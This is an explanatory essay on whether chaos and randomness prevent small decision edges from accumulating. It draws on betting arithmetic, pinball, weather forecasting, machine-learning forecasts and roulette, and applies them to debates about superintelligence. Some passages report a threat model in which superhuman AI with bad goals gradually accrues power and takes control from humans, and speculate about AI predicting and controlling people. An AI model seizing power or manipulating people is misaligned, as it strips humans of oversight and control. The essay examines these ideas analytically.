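# Whether chaos and noise stop small decision advantages from accumulating

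## What the argument says and the terms it uses

An investor, a general, a firm or a computer program may make the right decision slightly more often than its rivals. One argument holds that this small advantage will not eventually carry it far ahead of them, because the world is so chaotic and so full of chance that small advantages are lost before they can add up. The reply is that luck averages out over enough decisions and the advantage remains. Much of the recent writing comes from people who ask what a machine far more intelligent than any human could do, but the argument concerns decisions in general, and a betting game can illustrate it.

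Two players each make a long series of even-money bets, winning or losing one stake every time. The first is right 51% of the time and the second 50%, and they bet on separate events. After 100 bets each, the better player is ahead in about 53 contests out of 100, behind in 42 and level in the rest, so an onlooker could hardly tell who was better. After 10,000 bets each, she is ahead in about 92 contests out of 100. After a million, her lead is about 20,000 stakes, give or take about 1,400, and the chance that the weaker player leads is negligible. A long enough series therefore makes her lead large in stakes and almost certain, but she has still won only about 2% more bets than her rival, roughly 510,000 to 500,000.

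Edges this small occur in ordinary objects. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, collected 350,757 flips and found that coins landed slightly more often on the side that faced up before the toss. Anyone who bets on that side therefore has a slight advantage over someone who guesses. A hundred flips would be too few to establish this, because luck typically shifts the share of same-side landings by five percentage points in a hundred flips, compared with less than a tenth of a point in 350,757.

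### Edge, noise and independence

The *edge*, written ε, is the average amount per decision by which one decision-maker's result exceeds a rival's, or break-even. The better player wins a stake 51% of the time and loses one 49% of the time, so her edge is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 stakes per bet. The *noise*, written σ, is the standard deviation of a single decision's result due to things the decision-maker cannot foresee. A standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. Every bet ends at +1 or −1, about one stake away from the average of 0.02, so σ is very nearly 1, about fifty times the edge.

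Decisions are *independent* when their chance errors carry no information about one another. Separate coin tosses are independent, but ten loans to firms that all sell to the same customer are not, because that customer's bankruptcy would cause all ten loans to default. Together, the loans count as only one trial of the lender's judgement.

### Chaos, true randomness and other agents

*Chaos* is deterministic motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. One of the model cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) is the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

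x(t+1) = α · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

When α is 4, two runs that start at 0.3000 and 0.3001 still differ by only about 0.0005 after four steps, but by the twelfth step they are at 0.55 and 0.15. The rule has no randomness, yet measuring the starting value to three decimal places would not be enough to tell which run would follow. The gap between neighbouring runs grows on average like e^(λt), where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, until it is as wide as the system allows. The *prediction horizon* is the time after which a forecast of the exact state is no better than long-run averages.

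A chaotic system is therefore hard to predict because small uncertainties about its starting state grow. In a truly random system, even the complete state at one moment would not determine what happens next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes unpredictable outcomes from outcomes that occur by chance, in the sense of a physical probability, and a chaotic system can produce unpredictable outcomes without chance. Better instruments lengthen a forecast of a chaotic system, at least for a while, whereas on the standard reading of quantum mechanics no instrument could reveal when a given radioactive atom will decay. In real systems, chaos often amplifies randomness that exists at small scales. In a pinball calculation by Heninger (2023), an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks on the board within 12 bounces.

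Other agents are a further source of surprise, and they differ from both chaos and noise because they can respond to what they expect a decision-maker to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a traveller who must choose among three bridges. One is safe, the second has falling rocks, and the third has cobras. If she can work out that the rocks would kill her 10% of the time and the cobras 20%, her problem is solved, since neither will change in response to her calculations. But if an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at whichever bridge she seems likely to choose, the safe bridge becomes the obvious place for an ambush. That gives her a reason to avoid it, but the pursuer can work that out too, so past frequencies can't settle which bridge she should take.

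This makes it harder to infer from unpredictability that intelligence is worthless. A traveller can't out-think a rock, but she can gain by anticipating slightly better than her pursuer, though she loses that gain if the pursuer learns to anticipate as well as she does. Markets are the standard example. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) says that markets probably contain some chaos but are better modelled as "anti-inductive", meaning that traders have an incentive to look for patterns and act on them, so a pattern that was profitable last year may be gone because people noticed it.

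### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Exact prediction fails after a finite time, because small uncertainties grow.
2. Better reasoning therefore adds little to each decision.
3. What remains of each result is chance.
4. Chance swamps the small addition that better reasoning makes.
5. So no decision-maker comes to dominate the others.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the *ceiling claim*, which is that chaos keeps the edge per decision small however intelligent the decision-maker is. They follow *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) fairly closely. Heninger and Johnson argue against the idea, which they quote from Laplace, that nothing would be uncertain for a vast enough intellect. They consider a superintelligence that has unlimited cognitive ability but still has to obey physical law. It cannot measure anything with perfect precision,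 so its forecasts of a chaotic system also become unreliable after a time, and the system offers "diminishing returns to intelligence".

Premise 4, the *diffusion claim*, is that the random part of each result is so much larger than the edge that edges do not accumulate. Neither Heninger and Johnson nor Barak and Edelman make this claim. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue for a future "without one system that dominates all others" on the grounds that skill has diminishing returns at long horizons. The premise is a reconstruction, and the argument needs it or something like it because small advantages that accumulate could still produce a dominant party.

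Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that no amount of thought could lift the 51% player to 52%. The ceiling claim is then true of her, but the diffusion claim is still false over a million independent bets, because she is virtually certain to finish ahead. Now suppose that a player who is right 70% of the time, with an edge twenty times as large, and a 50% rival make three bets each. Even with no ceiling on her skill, she finishes ahead in only about 54 contests out of 100, roughly the same as the 51% player over a hundred bets, because three decisions are too few for her skill to show. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other, and showing that the weather or the brain is chaotic does not settle whether small advantages accumulate.

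The steps inside the ceiling claim also have gaps. Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone, since a decision may depend on something other than the exact state. A casino cannot predict where the roulette ball will land, but it profits from knowing how often the ball lands in each pocket. Heninger and Johnson accept that in relatively simple chaotic systems the statistics of the motion stay predictable, and that a superintelligence might forecast them better than people do. They add that some chaotic systems are harder to predict because the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. The gap in premise 3 is that what a decision-maker fails to foresee may be a rival's move rather than chance.

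Whether prediction has a ceiling is a separate question from how low that ceiling is. Some versions of the argument put it very low. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* argues that if physics makes the universe unpredictable beyond a certain level of detail, any growing intelligence must reach a point where its forecasts stop improving, so there is no danger of a runaway AI. The forum post *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that the same reasoning would show that humans cannot plan either. To avoid that conclusion, a defender has to claim that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, which is very hard to show and hard to reconcile with the expectation of further human progress. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly notes that limits to prediction exist, but that it does not follow that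 humans are close to them. AI Impacts takes a middle position, that chaos may make the gap in skill between AI and humans smaller than one would expect, though nobody has shown it to be near zero.

The difference between a small edge and no edge matters because of the *averaging reply*. Over n independent decisions, the total edge grows in proportion to n, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of n. Any edge above zero, however small, therefore outgrows the noise if the decisions go on long enough.

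The reply holds under three conditions. First, there must be many decisions. How many depends on the ratio of noise to edge, so a player with a tiny edge may need more bets than she can make in a lifetime. Second, the errors must be independent, or close to it. If a thousand choices rest on the same mistaken belief, the error does not average out. Third, the decision-maker must survive, since a player who runs out of money on the fortieth bet cannot make the rest, whatever her edge. The arithmetic is sound, so a defender of the diffusion claim does best to challenge one of these conditions.

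### Why people ask this about advanced AI

Some accounts of the danger from AI depend on advantages accumulating. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) first summarises the case she means to criticise, that superhuman AI systems with bad goals would probably take control of the future from humans. They might do so rapidly, through overwhelming technology or a burst of self-improvement, which would depend little on small edges accumulating. Or they might do so gradually, by accruing power and resources, which would be more available to them than to humans "on average" because they are far more intelligent. That advantage is an edge in the sense defined above, since it holds on average and builds up over time. If chaos and noise stop edges from accumulating, the gradual route is closed, or at least much slower.

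Grace doubts the gradual route, mostly for reasons other than chaos. She imagines two parties, Charlotte and David, to separate two ideas. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have a still larger share later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will end up with the larger share, even if the rival starts with more money, allies and standing. She knows of no good reason to believe either. As part of her evidence, she notes that people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Over a forty-year career, that adds up to between $240,000 and $740,000, but it gives nobody control over anyone else. The figure also compares humans with humans, so it is weak evidence about a much wider gap in intelligence.

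She lists chaos under "headroom", the room for improvement above human performance. She writes that AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, and she describes a possible world in which plans can become only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty makes them unworkable. She still guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, and she expects plenty in competitive tasks, where further gains in skill keep helping as long as the opponent keeps competing.

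Joshua Achiam, who was Head of Mission Alignment at OpenAI when *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* appeared, describes the disagreement with two analogies from physics. In *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, a post on his site Just Josh, he contrasts people who think the impact of AGI (artificial general intelligence) will resemble chaos theory with people who think it will resemble statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles. In the chaos view, the long-term future is acutely sensitive to small things that people do now, within a narrow window. In the statistical view, many AI systems arrive gradually, the effects of abrupt shocks average out over many events, and even the most intense present efforts amount to noise around an average path.

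Neither picture clearly favours one side of the argument about edges. If small causes can have large effects, any act could be decisive, but a cleverer actor gains an advantage only if she can foresee which small act leads where. Statistical mechanics can support the averaging reply as well as the diffusion claim, because individual shocks vanish in the total but motion in a common direction remains. If all the molecules in a room drift slightly the same way, their collisions do not cancel the drift, and people in the room feel a draught. A persistent edge is a drift of this kind. Achiam describes his view as something like 10% chaos and 90% statistical, and he still thinks that careless decisions about how to bring AI into the world could do a lot of harm and prevent much of the future benefit.

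## How chaos limits prediction

The ceiling claim starts from a sound piece of mathematics. In a chaotic system with Lyapunov exponent λ, a small starting error d grows to about d · e^(λt) after a time t. A forecaster who can tolerate an error no larger than D can therefore see ahead until d · e^(λT) = D. Solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) · ln(D/d)

If D is about as wide as the range over which the system normally moves, T is the prediction horizon. The horizon depends only logarithmically on the starting error d, so measuring ten times more precisely lengthens it by ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ. The next tenfold improvement adds the same amount, even if it is much harder to achieve.

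The logistic map from the previous section can be used to check the formula. With α at 4, its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so the gap between two neighbouring runs doubles at each step on average. By the formula, a gap of 0.0001 should reach 0.4 after ln(4,000)/ln 2, or about 12 steps, and the runs from 0.3000 and 0.3001 are 0.4 apart at the twelfth step. But doubling is only the average rate, and after four steps the gap between these runs is about 0.0005, compared with 0.0016 under steady doubling.

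*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a similar experiment with the rule x(t+1) = x(t)² − 1.9, treating x as a position in metres and each step as a second. If the starting position is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring the position a million times more precisely extends that to 74 seconds. Measuring it to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which the paper assumes is the limit of measurement, makes the forecast last only 3.14 times as long as the original 49 seconds.

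### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a pinball calculation for AI Impacts, Heninger uses geometry to derive how errors grow. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces off the disks without losing speed. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and its outgoing path makes an angle of 2θ with its incoming path. A second ball on a parallel path, shifted sideways by a tiny amount db, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), so the two balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, they are 2L · dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than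 1, this separation is at least (2L/R) · db.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. With disks of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, the factor is 5, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. After 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit the centre of a disk, the other would miss it.

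A player who could place the ball only to within a micrometre, 10,000 times less precisely, could still predict about 6 bounces. The extra precision adds ln(10,000)/ln 5 bounces, which is fewer than 6.

Heninger takes an atom's width as the smallest possible uncertainty in position, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. But for a ball of about 80 grams, the principle would allow a precision nearer to 10⁻¹⁷ metres, so his quantum limit is too high. In practice, the constant jostling of the atoms in the ball and the disks limits precision more than the principle does. The mistake has almost no effect on his argument, because the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Ten million times more precision would add only about ten bounces.

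The calculation applies to a ball that nobody touches after launch, but professional players catch it on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable.

### Flows with many scales of motion

In pinball and in the logistic map, the horizon T grows slowly but, in principle, without limit as d shrinks towards zero. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that the horizon in some fluids does have an upper limit. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) quotes his conclusion that two nearly identical states would come to differ as much as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

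Small motions become unpredictable faster than large ones. Forecast errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the turbulent eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Because the motions interact, errors in the eddies eventually spread to the low-pressure system.

Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for 7 days. Suppose that observations are perfect, so that the only error comes from ignoring whatever happens inside a box. Halving the size of the boxes removes the errors at the scale just below the old limit, but the errors that remain, at smaller scales, grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement buys 3.5 more days instead of 7. The next halving buys 1.75 days, and the total after endless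 halvings is

7 · (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

An infinitely fine model could therefore predict only twice as far ahead as the original. In the horizon formula, λ rises as the error shrinks instead of staying constant, and it rises fast enough to cancel the benefit of better measurement.

Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect. In a 1972 talk informally describing his 1969 result, Lorenz introduced the image of a butterfly in Brazil setting off a tornado in Texas. The popular version of the effect is usually traced to a three-equation model he published in 1963. That model is chaotic, but it has no small eddies inside large ones, and a forecaster can see as far ahead in it as she likes if she makes the starting error small enough.

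Whether the prediction horizon is finite depends on how a flow's energy is divided between large and small motions. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to the 1969 model: Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for the "5/3" energy spectrum, which is typical of a different kind of turbulence. A generalised version of the model gives a finite horizon for flows with the 5/3 spectrum, but an unlimited one for two-dimensional flow with its own spectrum, in which small eddies contain much less energy. Lorenz's mechanism therefore still holds, though not for every flow. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the exact equations of fluid motion have a finite horizon.

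The length of the limit also can't be inferred from the mechanism alone. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but "says nothing about the rate of decay", and that the first estimates of the rate came from very simple models. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in whose early model of the atmosphere errors doubled every five days. They also cite more recent simulations that put the limit at around 17 days in the middle latitudes and above 20 in the tropics.

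### Weather forecasting with machine learning

A conventional weather model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from the equations of physics. Newer models are neural networks that learn to predict the next state from about 40 years of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks have outperformed the best physical models at forecasts of up to 10 days and, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the networks failed to forecast extremes more severe than any in their training data, and others in which physical models did better on record-breaking events.

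This success came as a surprise. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and sees what happened next. A neural network instead learns a general rule and can apply what it learned in one region to another. The apparent limit on prediction from data therefore came largely from the search method. Anyone who claims that forecasters are already close to the limit set by chaos has to rule out that they are similarly limited by their methods.

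Chaos still limits the networks' forecasts, but the networks don't simulate it the way physical models do. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran several forecasts from almost identical starting conditions on one such network, Pangu-Weather. The differences between the forecasts grew only slowly, without the rapid growth that a physical model produces.

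Selz and Craig extended the test to six models of different designs in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect* (2026). They shrank the normal uncertainty about the starting state to a thousandth of its size and compared the growth of error with that in a physical model detailed enough to resolve storm clouds. None of the six reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth, and so behaved as if the atmosphere were more predictable than it is. In others, errors grew quickly because of numerical noise, which in some cases vanished when Selz and Craig ran the model on a different type of processor.

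Chen and colleagues examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the fast initial growth of the smallest errors. Both of these studies rest on forecasts from a single date, 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts started monthly over two years.

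Their explanation is that the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the networks learn the average effect of those motions on large weather patterns but not how errors in the small motions grow. To test this, they trained 12 networks of identical design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data developed something close to a butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

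The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that advance the forecast by different amounts of time. The version that advances a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Errors grew faster in the version that advances an hour at a time, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the hourly version needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step can add its own error.

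A network that does not reproduce the butterfly effect can therefore forecast large weather patterns well, but its slow error growth is poor evidence about how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. The finite limit may also matter little for current forecasts. Selz and Craig (2026) cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main source of error only once forecasters had cut their uncertainty about the starting state to about a tenth of its current level. Until then, most forecast error comes from larger errors in the starting state. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a similar conclusion from simulations of two winter storms, in which errors at the largest scales dominated.

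### Forecasts optimised in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim that useful forecasts are possible well beyond two weeks. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, to make forecasts from 732 starting times spread over 2020. For each starting time, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as the normal uncertainty in data on the starting state.

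The adjusted starting conditions cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecast to 32 days of later weather. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, which is a correlation of 0.6 between the forecast and observed departures from normal.

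They argue that this is hard to reconcile with the accepted view. If small-scale errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting state should track the real atmosphere for a month. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large patterns only weakly.

But their method uses the weather it is supposed to predict, and chaos makes that kind of fitting easier. The two runs of the logistic map are far apart by the twelfth step, and starts between 0.3000 and 0.3001 produce every value in between. Someone who already knows the twelfth value can therefore find a start that produces it, but this does not show that she could have predicted it.

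In the longest runs, which fitted a month of global weather, the adjustable starting values amounted to only about 1.6% of the values to be matched, so the optimisation could not simply have encoded the month's weather in them. The adjustments could still have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starts to Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of that difference arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only part of the adjusted information. But if the adjustments had only brought the starting state closer to the truth, a second good model should have gained more from them.

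A later experiment by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthens this doubt. They kept the starting state fixed and instead adjusted a small part of the network to fit the later weather. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so the size of an improvement isn't enough to tell whether the error came from the starting state or the model. They then adjusted both together and accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvement from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the remaining changes were closer to real corrections of the starting state.

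With starting states found in hindsight, a model can therefore follow the large-scale weather of 2020 for about four weeks, which is evidence against treating two weeks as a proven barrier. This does not show that anyone could have found those starting states at the time, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no method for doing so. It also does not settle how predictable the atmosphere is, because the model they used lacks the small-scale error growth that is supposed to set the limit.

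### What stays predictable past the horizon

A forecast of a chaotic system's long-run statistics may still be reliable after a forecast of its exact state has failed. For almost any starting value, the logistic map with α at 4 has a long-run average of 0.5 and spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. Over a million steps, the runs from 0.3000 and 0.3001 would give nearly the same proportions.

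Climate records show how often it snows in Oslo on a given day in January, even though nobody can say in July whether it will snow on that day the following year. Forecasters can also estimate probabilities, which are less definite than an exact forecast but more specific than a climate average. They typically run a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states and report the share of runs in which it rains. Palmer notes that the runs stay close together when the atmosphere is in a predictable state and spread widely when it is not, so forecasters can also judge how far to trust the forecast.

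This knowledge depends on the statistics staying the same. Heninger and Johnson allow for two exceptions. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics drift, as if someone kept resizing the pockets of a roulette wheel between spins. In multistable chaos, the statistics depend on the starting state, as if a casino had several different wheels and a difference too small to measure determined which one was used. A long record from one wheel would then give the wrong odds for another.

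Some patterns can survive even when chaos makes the details of a system unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson give the example of how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small motions. They say that such patterns are hard to find and that a superintelligence might discover ones that people have missed, though it could not recover those details.

### How much further a better forecaster could see

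Heninger and Johnson argue that intelligence has ceilings, and they give two reasons why a machine might be unable to do much better than people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well. Chaos can make a task too hard for anyone to do well, and they think predicting human behaviour may be one such task. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they can also behave regularly. If that chaos carries through to what people do, a machine could not reliably predict how someone would respond to everything it might say, and it would be harder for the machine to control them precisely for long. They acknowledge that whether it carries through is an open question, because some level of the brain between molecules and behaviour may damp the errors.

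Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than today's people and computers can. His example was the three-body problem, which involves predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity. The essay is otherwise very optimistic about what powerful AI could do.

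The formula supports him when present measurements are already precise. If a forecaster knows the starting state to ten decimal places, a millionfold improvement to sixteen places extends her horizon by only about 60%. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* includes a run of the three-body problem in which the forecast lasted 1,865 seconds with a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres and 10,394 seconds with an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres. The second forecast lasted 5.6 times as long, more than the roughly 3.5 times that a constant growth rate would give, but its starting error was 25 orders of magnitude smaller.

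The claim is weaker when present precision is poor. A pinball player who can aim only to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces, and with atomic precision she could predict twelve. The gain is only ten bounces, but she can predict six times as far ahead. Weather lies between these cases. Machine forecasts in the tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues stayed useful for about nine days. A simulation study cited by Vonich and Hakim found that cutting the starting error to a tenth would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

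The formula also assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect and only the starting state is uncertain. If the model is wrong, better reasoning can extend the horizon without better measurements, up to the limit set by the starting error. Chaos alone therefore does not justify Amodei's "marginally", though it is a reasonable guess for well-measured systems with known laws, such as three bodies in space.

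Even when a smaller starting error extends the horizon only slightly, it can make predictions before the horizon much more accurate. At any fixed time t, the error is d · e^(λt), so a starting error ten times smaller leaves an error ten times smaller, while both errors remain small. After five bounces, a pinball placed to within a micrometre could be about 3 millimetres off course, and one placed ten times more precisely only 0.3 millimetres. The greater precision extends the horizon by less than two bounces, but it lets a player who must make a decision at the fifth bounce predict the ball's position ten times more precisely.

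## What a limited forecast is worth in a decision

Limits on prediction support the ceiling claim only if better forecasts would do little to improve decisions. A forecast has value only if it changes what somebody does. Meteorologists calculate that value with the *cost-loss model*, in which a decision-maker can pay for protection against a harmful event or take the risk.

Suppose a fruit grower can protect her crop against frost for 30 a night. Frost comes on 30% of nights and costs her 100 if the crop is unprotected. If she knows only this base rate, protecting every night costs her 30 a night, and never protecting costs her the same on average (0.3 × 100 = 30).

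Suppose she receives a weak forecast. It puts the chance of frost at 35% on half the nights and 25% on the other half, and frosts occur at those rates. Protection costs 30 and an unprotected frost costs 100, so protection is worth buying when the chance of frost is above 30%. On the 35% nights she pays 30 for protection instead of losing 35 on average, and on the 25% nights she goes without it and loses 25 on average. Her expected expense falls to 27.5 a night, 2.5 less than that of a neighbour who knows only the base rate. With a perfect forecast she would protect only on nights with frost, and her expected expense would be 0.3 × 30 = 9 a night.

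On any single night, luck still matters much more than the edge. If the neighbour protects every night, the difference between their expenses has a standard deviation of about 31, roughly twelve times the edge.

If protection costs 50, the same weak forecast gives her no edge, even though it is more accurate than the base rate. She should protect only when the chance of frost is above 50%, and it never is. So she never protects, and she loses 30 a night on average, as she would have without the forecast.

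The table shows her expected expense per night. It includes a better forecast, which puts the chance of frost at 60% on half the nights and at zero on the rest.

| What the grower knows | Protection costs 30 | Protection costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 30 | 30 |
| Weak forecast (35% or 25%) | 27.5 | 30 |
| Better forecast (60% or 0%) | 15 | 25 |
| Perfect forecast | 9 | 15 |

Early improvements in a forecast can also save nothing, while later ones do. Suppose protection costs 50, and a forecaster who used to give 30% every night now gives 50% on half the nights and 10% on the others. The forecasts are much more accurate, but they save the grower nothing. A further improvement half as large, to 60% and 0%, saves her 5 a night. Chaos makes each further gain in accuracy harder to achieve, but the decision may not change until the last of those gains.

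The cost of protection also affects how far ahead a forecast is useful. As the forecast's range increases, its probabilities move closer to the base rate, and they equal it at the prediction horizon. A grower whose protection costs 50 stops benefiting at the range where forecasts no longer exceed 50%, which may be well before the horizon. A grower whose protection costs 30 gets some benefit almost until the horizon.

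### Beating a roulette wheel

In some decisions, a rough forecast of a chaotic system is enough for a large edge. A roulette ball first circles the rim of the wheel, slowing fairly regularly, and then drops, hits metal deflectors and bounces between the pockets. The bounces are chaotic, but the earlier motion is not very hard to predict. Casinos usually accept bets for a while after the croupier releases the ball, so a player who times the ball and the wheel can estimate which part of the wheel will be under the ball when it drops. The bounces then scatter the ball, but not so widely that every pocket becomes equally likely.

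In 1961, the mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a pocket-sized computer to predict roulette. In *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (1998), Thorp describes how one of them timed the ball and wheel with switches under his toes, while the other heard a tone through an earpiece indicating which group of five neighbouring numbers to bet on. In their tests, the expected profit was 44% of the stake. This means their five numbers won about 20% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance on an American wheel with 38 pockets. The device worked in Las Vegas, but the earpiece wires kept breaking and the two never bet large sums.

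In *Predicting the Outcome of Roulette* (2012), Michael Small and Chi Kong Tse reported an expected return of at least 18% on a European wheel, where a random bet loses 2.7% on average. The ball landed in the half of the wheel they had predicted in 13 of 22 spins. A winning bet spread over 18 of the 37 pockets doubles the money, so the return is 2 × 13/22 − 1, or 18%. But someone guessing at random would do at least that well in about 22% of such trials, so 22 spins are too few to establish the size of the edge.

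A roulette player can profit from a forecast only slightly better than chance. On a single-zero wheel, a random even-money bet on 18 pockets wins 48.6% of the time. A player who raises that above 50% makes a profit on average, without having to know which pocket the ball will land in. The casino can remove this edge by closing the betting before the ball is released.

### Intelligence and long-term plans

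A roulette player needs to predict only a few seconds ahead. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that returns to intelligence shrink as the planning horizon lengthens. A complex weather model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but for a date months away neither does better than the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. They expect the same of economies and societies, where many unpredictable people interact. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to spend effort on moderately difficult questions, because rules of thumb are good enough for the easiest ones and nothing helps with the hardest.

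They apply this to two imaginary firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They accept that AI engineers may far outperform unaided human ones, since people can test a bridge design before building it. But they expect an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one, because nobody can test a ten-year strategy that way. Since the human chief executive also uses AI, their conclusion is easier to defend than a claim about people working alone.

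As evidence, Barak and Edelman use a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that gives Swedish men's average scores on the army's entrance tests by occupation. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Doctors were about 1.2 standard deviations above the average for all men tested, the chief executives 0.85 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

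The test could not have shown a group to be three standard deviations above average. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so that group would need a score of 11. But leaders average well below 9, which still needs explaining.

One pattern in the same data fits the horizon argument badly. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored 5.8 on average, those of firms with 25 to 249 scored 6.2, and those of the largest firms scored 6.7, almost the same as the lawyers. Running a larger firm usually means planning further ahead and for more people, so if intelligence mattered less for such plans, one would expect scores to fall, or at least not rise, as firm size increased.

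The average score in an occupation also shows who gets the job, which is different from how much a higher score would improve the work. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and another quality that chief executives need, such as charisma, would explain the Swedish data. The average can also be low without a trade-off. Suppose a post goes to the best candidate in a thousand. The people appointed will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence if only intelligence counts, but only about 1.1 if it is one of ten unrelated qualities that count equally. Yet an extra standard deviation of intelligence adds the same amount to a candidate's total in both cases.

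Barak and Edelman doubt that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, because companies pay so much for the ones they have. The Swedish figures give this some support. Chief executives of the largest firms earned about three times as much as doctors, so boards could probably have attracted people with higher scores if they had wanted them. This suggests that boards get more from other qualities at the margin, but it doesn't show that extra intelligence would be worth almost nothing with those qualities held constant. The data also cover only ordinary human differences, and the average scores of all these occupations are within one standard deviation of each other.

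AI Impacts accepts that the marginal benefit of more intelligence falls as the horizon lengthens, but argues that the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall. When a system is chaotic, decision-makers rely on rules of thumb, and it is difficult to find good rules and know when to use them. Someone planning a picnic can look up the average weather for the season, but there is no published base rate for a new industry.

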